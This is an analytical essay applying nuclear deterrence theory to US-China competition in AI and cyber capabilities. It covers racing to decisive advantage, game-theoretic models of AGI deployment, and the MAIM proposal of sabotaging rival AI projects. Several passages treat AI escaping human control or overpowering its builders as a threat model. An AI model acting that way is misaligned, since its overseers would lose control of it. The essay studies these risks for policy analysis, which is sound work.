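# Does deterrence stability apply to great-power competition in AI and cyber capabilities?

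## What deterrence and stability mean

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by convincing it that the act would bring it more harm than gain, or would probably fail. States practised deterrence long before anyone had a theory of it. Most of the theory dates from the early Cold War, when American strategists tried to work out what would keep the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other with nuclear weapons. Strategists now apply this theory to the rivalry between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) and in cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to break into other people's computer systems and to protect one's own. They disagree about how well it fits. Some expect the rivalry to settle into a balance that holds each side back, and others expect a race that one side can win for good. Much of the disagreement is about whether conditions that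 held for bombers and missiles also hold for software and data centres, so this section starts with those conditions.

### Punishment, denial and the arithmetic of a threat

A state that deters by punishment threatens to retaliate, so that even if the attack succeeds, the attacker will lose something worth more to it than what it gains. A state that deters by denial prepares to make the attack fail. For punishment it might use missiles that can reach an enemy's cities, and for denial, mines off an invasion beach. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) set out to bring the two ideas in its title into one framework. Denial serves both, since the forces that make an attack look hopeless are the same ones that would have to fight it. Schaub (2009) explains punishment and denial through a single comparison, in which the rival weighs what it expects from complying against what it expects from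 defying. Denial reduces what the rival expects to gain by defying, while punishment increases what it expects to lose.

The simplest version of that comparison needs three quantities. Let G be what the attacker gains, C what retaliation would cost it, and q the chance, in the attacker's own estimate, that retaliation comes. The threat deters when

q × C > G

If an attack would gain a rival 100 and retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000, q must exceed 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1, to deter the attack. A rival who thinks the threat is 85 per cent likely to be a bluff still faces an expected loss of 150, which outweighs the gain, and does not attack. This is why nuclear threats can work even when hardly anyone is sure that a government would carry them out. If retaliation would inflict a loss of only 125, q must exceed 0.8, so the milder threat works only if the attacker is nearly certain of retaliation.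 Denial deters by lowering the expected gain. A defence that halves the chance of success cuts that gain from 100 to 50, and q then has to exceed only 0.05 for the original threat to work.

The formula assumes that a rival who does nothing loses nothing, which is often false. Japan's leaders in 1941 thought they might well lose a war with the United States, but they thought that not fighting would be worse. If a state expects to lose 200 by waiting, an attack that gains 100 leaves it 300 better off than waiting would, so q has to exceed 0.3. The World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018) treats the aggressor's motives as the first and in some ways decisive variable, and holds that large-scale aggression grows out of intense fear more often than opportunism. A government that believes its rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead in AI has a great deal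 to lose by waiting, and threats that would ordinarily deter it may not.

Each term in the inequality corresponds to something the deterring state must supply. It needs the capability to impose C, and it needs credibility, since q is only as high as the rival believes it to be. It also has to communicate the threat clearly enough that the rival can tell which act will bring the punishment. *Understanding Deterrence* (2020) groups these requirements slightly differently, under the aggressor's motivation, the defender's clarity about what it wants to prevent and how it will respond, and the defender's capability and will to follow through. It also warns against equating the strength of deterrence with the local military balance.

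A deterrent threat must make clear which act is forbidden, a requirement that is easy to overlook because the act was obvious in the classic cases. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) points out that denial leaves little room for misreading the trigger, which is physical contact with an invading army. Punishment for a forbidden AI project has no such obvious trigger. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that neither power is likely to have intelligence good enough to show when a rival had reached superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The threat must also be conditional, because a state that expects to be punished whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

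### The ability to strike second

For nuclear weapons, both q and C depend on what the victim of a surprise attack would have left. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND essay that became a founding text of nuclear strategy, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that almost everyone was neglecting this capability. The common view was that two nuclear powers deterred each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that aggression would be folly even if the Soviets had ten thousand warheads and missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers.

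Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would never arrive. Even if the United States scattered them over ten sites in very strong shelters, he put each bomber's chance of surviving the attack on it at about one in a million. With ten bombers, the chance that at least one survives is roughly one in 100,000, and at that q the loss from retaliation would have to exceed ten million to outweigh a gain of 100. The number of weapons a country has, even if it matches the enemy's, is therefore a poor measure of deterrence.

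He listed six hurdles that a retaliating force must clear. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. If, for simplicity, the force passes or fails each of the five wartime hurdles as a whole, with a 90 per cent chance at each, it clears all five about 59 per cent of the time, because the chances multiply. An attacker can concentrate on the weakest hurdle and ignore the rest, since cutting just one of those chances to 10 per cent lowers the total to under 7 per cent, which is below the 0.1 that the worked example requires.

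Wohlstetter was arguing for a costly programme of protection, so his pessimism about the 1960s should be discounted somewhat. For instance, he warned against expecting miracles from the new Polaris missile submarines, but missile submarines are now among the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. His method has held up better than his forecast. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worry about two of the same hurdles: AI that helps to find submarines and mobile missiles threatens survival, and cyberattacks on command systems threaten the order to retaliate. They also raise a problem that Wohlstetter did not consider, which is that an attacker who disables nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons may expect the victim to hesitate to respond with them.

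### Two kinds of stability, and why neither is peace

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by rushing to build up its weapons (arms-race stability). Trinkunas and Lin define it more narrowly, as the absence of any rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use, so a balance could meet their definition while both sides built weapons as fast as they could.

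The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described how crisis stability fails through a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Neither side wants war, but each suspects that the other may strike, and each knows that it is better to strike first than second. Suppose a state would lose 600 in a war it starts, 1,000 in a war its rival starts, and nothing in peace. If it strikes, it loses 600. If it waits, its expected loss is 1,000 times the chance that the rival strikes. Once the state puts that chance above 0.6, it has reason to attack even if it wants peace, and its preparations give the rival the same reason. Now suppose both sides have missiles that the other cannot find in a first strike. Striking first then saves almost nothing. If the loss from a war the state starts rises to 950, say, it would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before it had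 reason to strike first.

A state can therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons are safe, an odd conclusion that Schelling developed further in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, observes that the early arms-control writers rarely said this openly about Soviet forces, though their logic implied it. He also finds that the theory concentrated on the advantage of striking first and the perceived likelihood of war, and largely neglected what states expected from a world that stayed at peace. It takes less fear to push a state into attacking if it expects that future to be bleak. War can also start without crisis instability. If the rival is simply aggressive, Jervis notes, the danger may lie in too few threats, and measures that reassure a frightened opponent can encourage a greedy one.

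Arms-race stability depends more on whether attack or defence is cheaper to build. Glenn Kent, then a US Air Force brigadier general, spent most of a year studying every programme that might limit the damage from a Soviet attack, from missile defence to fallout shelters. According to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study found that the Soviets could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, at less expense. When attack is cheaper, neither side can buy safety, and a rush to build defences makes little sense. If a new technology makes defence cheaper than attack, the incentive to race returns, even if neither side is tempted to strike first.

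Neither property guarantees peace. One reason is the stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder named in 1965. If both sides are sure that nuclear war is too terrible to start, each may feel free to fight at lower levels. Trinkunas and Lin cite Pakistan, whose nuclear weapons have so far deterred major Indian retaliation for attacks by militants whom Pakistan sponsors. They interpret the war in Ukraine partly the same way, since Russia invaded and Western states openly arm Ukraine, but both stay below the nuclear threshold.

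The paradox is weaker than it seems because it treats the levels of violence as separate. Jervis argues that leaders know they are not. Any fight could escalate out of control, and that risk deters leaders, which is what Schelling meant by a "threat that leaves something to chance". In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which helped convince President Kennedy that the confrontation had become too dangerous to continue. So a stable nuclear balance permits lesser conflicts, but they can still escalate.

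### The security dilemma and a balance that moves

States also build weapons out of fear, and those weapons frighten other states. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open, but that navy also threatened every country with colonies or overseas trade. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis judges that the British were half right but overlooked how exposed German trade already was to their ships.

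Jervis reproduces a British army memo of 1903 that shows this reasoning. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, and Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain, but it would still be much better off than if Russia had built alone. The memo therefore favoured building. Jervis remarks that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

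The security dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and neither side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. It eases when either condition does not hold. AI can make the two kinds of preparation hard to tell apart, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help its owner repair flaws in its own software or exploit those in someone else's.

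The two railways are also a small example of an equilibrium. The rivals end where they began relative to each other, but only because both moved. A static equilibrium lasts because nothing important changes, as when a treaty freezes two arsenals and inspectors count them. In a dynamic equilibrium, both sides keep changing, but the balance lasts because each offsets the other's gains before the other can use them decisively. Strategists had this idea early. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter's essay, argued that deterrent strength "must be dynamic, not static". But it also called for overwhelming strength, and two rivals who both followed that advice would be in an arms race.

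The Modern War Institute essay describes how AI could affect the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them. Better sensors and faster analysis help the finder, while better decoys, false signals and forged images help the hider. The essay predicts that decisive leads will be short-lived and hard to recognise at the time. It suggests that the resulting uncertainty could encourage arms racing but make a first strike less tempting, which would be crisis stability without arms-race stability. The forecast has good historical precedent, but AI could still break the pattern.

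Better evidence for such an equilibrium than a long peace would be a record in which one side repeatedly pulls ahead and the other catches up or finds a counter before the leader can turn its advantage into something decisive. For example, the balance holds if a rival needs eight months to offset a new capability and the leader needs two years to field it across its armed forces, but the same eight months become dangerous if the leader learns to field it in six. A long peace would not be enough, because it could come from luck or from a leader who chose not to use a usable lead, as some say of the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Growing catch-up times would be evidence against an equilibrium, and so would leads that make the next lead easier to obtain. Such self-reinforcing leads are the main worry about AI because of the AI research feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research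 that produces better AI systems.

### Cyber operations and the meaning of an AI lead

A cyber operation uses code or network access to get into someone else's computer systems and copy, change or block what is there. In espionage, the intruder copies files to read them and usually wants nobody to notice. Disruption stops a system from working, corrupts its data, or damages the machinery it controls. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Many attribute it to the United States and Israel. Trinkunas and Lin note that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its operations against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026.

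Espionage and attack differ clearly in their effects but are much harder to tell apart while an intrusion is under way. An intruder who enters a power company's network to look around may be able to use the same access to shut down equipment, so a defender who finds the break-in has to guess at its purpose, which creates a small-scale security dilemma. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that espionage can even be stabilizing if it gives each side a truer picture of the other's intentions.

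Whether cyber deterrence succeeds also depends on what it is expected to prevent. A RAND paper on deterrence across domains calls it successful when an opponent has no incentive to start or escalate conflict at any threshold in any domain. By that standard, every significant hack is a failure of deterrence. A paper from NUPI, the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, applies a more forgiving standard because many offensive cyber operations resemble crime more than strategic attack, and states deter crime only imperfectly. NUPI's standard seems more useful, provided that a government says which acts it regards as threats to national security. Otherwise, frequent data theft could make deterrence seem to have failed even when it was preventing more serious attacks, such as one on the power grid.

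"Leading in AI" is vaguer still. It can mean having the most capable models, having the most compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems), or using AI most widely in the economy and armed forces. The last depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology within a state or to other states. A country can be ahead on one measure and behind on another. The Modern War Institute essay cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as cost-efficient breakthroughs. They came as a surprise partly because observers had treated compute as a proxy for model quality. The essay also draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a state's ability to absorb a general-purpose technology at scale often matters more than its ability to invent it. If AI takes decades to spread, as electricity did, a laboratory's lead of a few months may have little effect on the military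 balance. But if a single model can give a decisive advantage soon after it is finished, a few months could be enough.

Those different expectations underlie three views of the rivalry. The first is that it is a race to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The second is that threats of sabotage can keep any state from winning that race, as in the proposed regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The third is that the United States and China will keep competing without either winning, much as states already compete in cyberspace below the level of armed conflict, in what some scholars call agreed competition.

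## The case that AI competition is a race to decisive dominance

Some strategists believe that the first state to control a powerful enough AI could permanently dominate its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use that definition to explain why people call this competition a race. A race has a finishing line. People don't speak of a GDP race, because a country with a smaller economy can catch up later. A decisive strategic advantage would be a finishing line because, once one state had it, the others could catch up only if that state let them.

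### What the advocates want

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes passages in which he compares the military advantage from superintelligence with that from nuclear weapons and expects those who have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". He fears that an authoritarian state could use it to make totalitarian rule permanent. He also thinks a lead would make the United States safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to be able to use part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making AI do what its designers intend, and then to oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

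Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made this a formal proposal. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* identifies the proposal as the top recommendation in the commission's annual report. Katzke and Futerman, writing that December, thought it had not yet had much influence on policy. Most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

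President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. His administration's stated aim is "global AI dominance", and it cites the danger of losing ground when it argues against regulation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out a different aim in an October 2024 essay. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei's aim requires a lead that never closes, while Trump's could be met by one that has to be won again every year, so Amodei's depends much more on the mechanism that is supposed to make a lead permanent.

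### From a research lead to a military one

The mechanism starts with the AI research feedback loop. Rendall and colleagues write that this loop could run in algorithms and software, in the quality of AI chips, and in the capacity to manufacture those chips at scale. Software changes fastest because it doesn't require building a factory first.

A feedback loop can turn a small lead into a large one even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose the follower repeats the leader's every step three months later. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 19 per cent ahead. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months, the second six, the third three, and so on, then by month 21 the leader has doubled its capability three times and the follower only twice, so the leader's AI is twice as capable. A little over two months later, it is nearly five times as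 capable. With diminishing returns, the capability gap shrinks. If the second doubling takes 24 months instead of six, the leader is only about 9 per cent ahead when it completes that doubling.

The next step in the argument is that better AI leads to military power. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, a state with AGI could automate most labour, including scientific research, and large groups of AI systems working together would give it an economy and a technology base that no rival could match. It would then use these to build weapons. Analysts worry about breakthroughs such as cyberattacks that no defender can block, new biological weapons, and ways to find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers.

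These breakthroughs could bring two kinds of dominance. A state with the best cyber weapons, drones and factories might win any war that stayed conventional, but its rival could still limit its demands by threatening to destroy a few of its cities. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might already win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to lose a major city to do so. The second kind, a full monopoly of power, also requires the leader to take away the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's "complete dominance" depends on this, though whether AI could do it is a separate question. Superiority in everything below the nuclear level would be very valuable, but the loser would remain a sovereign state with time to recover.

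The argument depends just as much on speed. Katzke and Futerman point out that a military advantage is always relative to what rivals have, so a slow improvement would probably not be decisive, even if it were eventually enormous. Rivals would see it coming and either build their own systems or interfere. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that any state can quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends largely on having many weapons such as drones, which have to be manufactured, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

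### Is the feedback loop running?

Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the loop are arguably visible already, because coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of those who answered gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Those experts know the field, but they were guessing about a situation nobody has observed.

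A developer's record of its own progress is more direct evidence, and Anthropic's automation index, published in September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration. AI could still be doing a large share of the work, because researchers have to wait for tasks that are not automated, such as experiments that need scarce compute. A laboratory that worked at double speed for a year while its rival worked at normal speed would turn a three-month lead into a 15-month one. Most of that gain would disappear if both had good coding agents.

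The missing acceleration is evidence that an explosion is not under way, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years. In the example of ever-faster doublings, the explosive case would look the same as steady growth before month 12, so early evidence is weak both for and against an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the loop would run into diminishing returns, while others reply that better algorithms might not face the limits that apply to adding more compute and data.

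A leader may also struggle to keep its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that diminishing returns make it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of a leader's model, a technique called distillation, or steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. If decisive dominance requires an AI 15 generations better than the rival's, a leader whose secrets escape after two or three generations would not achieve it.

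### Why a shared catastrophe might not restrain anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) challenges the common assumption that even fierce rivals would slow down if the technology might kill them all. It models two governments that are close to finishing an AGI and must each decide whether to deploy it first. The result is clearest when compared with the paper's nuclear version of the model, which follows the logic of deterrence by punishment.

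In the nuclear version, a state considers a first strike. V is what it gains if the strike succeeds, I is what the attack costs to mount, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation if it does not. A state that waits survives, so Tan sets the value of waiting at about zero. Striking is then worthwhile only if V is above

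V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Let I be 10 and D be 1,000. If the strike has a one in ten chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 9,100 to justify it, which is over nine times the damage from retaliation. If the chance is nine in ten, a prize of about 122 is enough. Deterrence therefore depends on a large D and a small π, and second-strike capability keeps π small.

In the AI version, V is the value of a working AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the chance that it turns out aligned. D is the loss that each side suffers if it does not. Suppose that the winner takes everything. The state that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. The state that comes second gets none of the prize but suffers the same catastrophe if the winner's AI escapes control, so it can expect −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe is in both expressions and cancels when a government compares them, which leaves

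V* = I / π

With the same numbers and a one in ten chance of alignment, the threshold falls from 9,100 to 100. If the prize is worth 500, going first has an expected value of −860 and going second −900, so a rational government goes first even though it expects a disaster. Tan calls this range of prize values, from 100 to 9,100, the suicide region. If the catastrophe becomes twice as bad, the top of the range rises to 18,100 and the bottom does not move. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race unless it also led governments to change the payoffs.

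The pressure to race grows if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Each side then believes that letting the rival go first raises the chance of catastrophe, so a large D becomes a reason to hurry. Suppose a government gives its own AGI an 11 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's 10 per cent. With the numbers above, that one-point difference lowers the threshold to zero, so the government would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it just to stop the rival from deploying. Tan also applies this reasoning to AI companies, and cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic must work at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

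These results depend on the model's assumptions, one of which is that the winner takes all. If the loser keeps a share S of the prize, the threshold becomes I / ((1 − 2S)π). A loser's share of 40 per cent raises the threshold from 100 to 500, and an equal split removes any reason to go first. But for deployment to wait until it is worthwhile for both sides taken together, the loser would need 49.7 per cent of the prize in this example. It is hard to imagine either government promising that much, or the other believing the promise.

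The model's most doubtful assumption, it seems to me, is that someone will go, because it compares going first only with going second and not with nobody going.

 A government that holds back in Tan's model can be certain that its rival will not. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r. Waiting then carries only that fraction of the danger, and the threshold becomes

V* = (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π

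The threshold is 100 when r is 1, as in Tan's AI race, and 9,100 when r is 0, as in his nuclear standoff. At even odds it is 4,600, and even a government that is 90 per cent sure of its rival's intentions should wait until the prize is worth 1,000. The catastrophe stops affecting the decision only if holding back does nothing to make it less likely. Tan accepts a version of this point. He contrasts his model, in which the race is already under way, with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND. In their model, states first choose whether to race, and restraint can be stable if the catastrophe is bad enough.

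Governments in Tan's model also have only two options, to deploy or to wait. Proposals for deterrence by sabotage are based on a third, which is to wreck a rival's project.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Rendall and colleagues object that a race makes losing control of AI more likely, because it takes time and money away from safety research and rewards whoever is least cautious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

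Advocates of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to do some of the work, so slowing down AI would also slow down safety research. This is a serious argument, but much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a test is useful only if the developer can risk stopping when a model fails it. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead can take that risk.

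*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that supports half of that answer. Two states each choose to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophic loss of control if they win, or to pause and develop AI safely but more slowly. Unlike in Tan's model, a state that pauses may still win, so pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe. With evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, the model's formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does. Above about 8.9 times, each prefers to pause even if the other races.

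The result changes when one state is well ahead. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it will pause whatever its rival does once losing control is about as bad as winning is good. The laggard will also pause only if losing control is nearly 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. A big lead therefore makes the leader more cautious, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but between those two thresholds it also gives the laggard a reason to gamble. The exact thresholds depend on the 15 per cent risk, which is a rough estimate based on expert surveys.

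Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this premise undermines the case for racing to build it. A rival that understood the advantage would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It would hold off if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead that gave it time for safety work. Espionage does not solve the problem. If rivals can steal the research, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, the American lead shrinks, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

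Winning the race could also endanger the winner. An AI that could overpower every foreign army could also overpower the country that built it, whether it escaped control or obeyed a small group of officials or executives. Katzke and Futerman think such an AI would make a coup much easier, which is a particular problem for anyone who wants to win the race in order to protect democracy.

They conclude that the competition is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2. The argument depends on that 2, which a government confident of controlling its AI would not accept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, assign 4 to a state that races alone and 3 to each state if both hold back. Even after they lower the payoff from a mutual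 race to reflect its dangers, racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. They instead base their case against racing on the claim that a state can influence what its rival does.

Katzke and Futerman concede that fear of the rival can outweigh fear of the technology. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds. The case for racing is therefore strongest for a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control, expects its rival's dominance to be disastrous and is sure that the rival will otherwise build superintelligence, which is a question of fact.

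### Is China in the race?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the race narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation. The US government would probably not have allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China, even under conditions, if it believed it was in a race for survival.

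There is some evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used his announcement to argue that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. But a company's investment plan is not a state project, and American companies make similar announcements. The lack of a visible Chinese programme is also weaker evidence against a race than it looks, because a government that wanted a decisive advantage would have good reason to hide its efforts.

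On the public record, China is competing hard in AI, but the claim that its government is racing for a decisive strategic advantage remains unproven. The evidence falls far short of the near-certainty that Tan's result requires. American policy, among other things, could change that. A Manhattan-style project would give Beijing a reason to start its own, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even talk of a race may push China into one.

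## The case that threats of sabotage keep AI rivals in balance

A government that fears a rival's AI project can try to sabotage it instead of outrunning it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on that option in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They named their proposed regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and this expectation is supposed to stop it from trying.

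### Why a state would attack a rival's project

The argument is that rivals could lose their independence if the leading country keeps control of its superintelligence, and their survival if it does not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* concludes that they have reason to stop the project either way. The fear of catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model, but it becomes a reason to attack once a government can disable its rival's project.

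Schmidt often illustrates the motive for sabotage with a competitor about six months behind the United States. He said in a Washington speech, reported by Fortune (2025), that a gap of that size might ordinarily allow a fairly stable balance. But if the leader's progress is about to become so steep that the follower can never catch up, the follower has to consider bombing the leader's data centres. The example depends on the AI research feedback loop, because without it a state six months behind could reach the leader's current level by waiting six months.

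The next premise is that large AI projects are easy to see and easy to break. Hendrycks and Khoja, restating the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), point to data centres that hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. They describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A project also needs chips, power, software and staff all at once, so a saboteur has to deprive it of only one. Wohlstetter saw the same advantage for an attacker whose opponent must clear a series of hurdles.

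Motive and opportunity do not guarantee that a government will act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. That is a good reason to expect governments to have the means ready, but a weaker reason to expect a president or party leader to use them against another nuclear power.

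### The ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most dangerous. Espionage is the lowest step, since a state must know what its rival is building. The next steps are covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. The highest step is wider hostilities, which can include threats to targets unrelated to AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that physical strikes are a last resort in this proposal.

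An escalation ladder lets a government match its response to the strength of its evidence. As an invented example, suppose a government would lose 1,000 if its rival achieved dominance, and let p be the chance that the rival's project would achieve this if left alone. A cyberattack has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the project and an expected loss of 20 from retaliation, so its value is 400p − 20. A missile strike has an 80 per cent chance and an expected loss of 200, so its value is 800p − 200. The cyberattack is worth making once p exceeds 0.05, but the missile strike is the better choice only when p exceeds 0.45. A government with mild suspicions would therefore use the cyberattack and keep its missiles for when it was much surer of the danger.

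If the government launched cyberattacks at a p as low as 0.05, 19 out of 20 of the projects it attacked would never have given anyone dominance. MAIM could therefore lead to a great deal of sabotage between two states even if neither was close to superintelligence.

### Why fortification is supposed to fail

The obvious defence is to build data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could attack the site during construction, and being underground would not protect the finished site from hackers or disloyal employees. The expense would also leave less money for chips, so a state that built underground would fall behind one that did not.

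The delay is the more convincing part of this argument. A superpower could probably find several hundred billion dollars if it thought its survival was at stake, but it could not recover four to eight lost years in a race decided by months. The argument is weaker if superintelligence is still far off, because a government that expected it in 15 years could start digging now and finish in time.

Partial protection might be worse than none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Likewise, in the worked example, if better security cuts the cyberattack's chance of success from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, the missile strike becomes the best option once p exceeds 0.25 instead of 0.45. The government would then fire missiles on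 much weaker evidence, even though the missiles and the rival's intentions had not changed.

### MAIM and nuclear deterrence compared

Hendrycks and Khoja say they draw the parallel with MAD to explain the idea, and that their case rests on features of AI. The two arrangements differ in almost every element.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | Cities, industry and armed forces | An AI project, with other assets at the top of the ladder |
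| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the feared AI exists |
| Loss to a state that ignores the threat | Possibly its whole society | The project, with the money and time spent on it |
| Need to identify the other side | The victim must know who attacked | None, because anonymous sabotage also works |
| Aim | No nuclear war, for as long as possible | No destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years |

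In Tan's comparison, the loser of an AI race has no credible second strike. It can't deter the winner by threatening punishment afterwards, so a state has to respond before its rival wins.

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project has a credible motive that a nuclear retaliator lacks, because it acts while it can still save itself. A government whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, which is why Cold War strategists worried so much about whether anyone would believe a threat to retaliate. But the threat of sabotage becomes less credible as the attacks escalate, since a government that fires missiles at data centres in a nuclear-armed country could bring about the destruction it hoped to avoid.

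MAIM has a corresponding weakness, which is that the target loses much less. Let G be the value of dominance, K the cost of the project, and s the chance that rivals stop it. Leaving aside the risk of losing control, the bid is not worth making when

K > (1 − s) × G

If dominance is worth 100 and the project costs 10, s must exceed 0.9. In the earlier nuclear example, a chance of retaliation just above 0.1 was enough to deter an attack for the same gain. If dominance is worth 1,000 at the same project cost, s must exceed 0.99. The argument assumes that dominance is enormously valuable, which gives rivals a motive for sabotage but also makes it harder for sabotage to deter.

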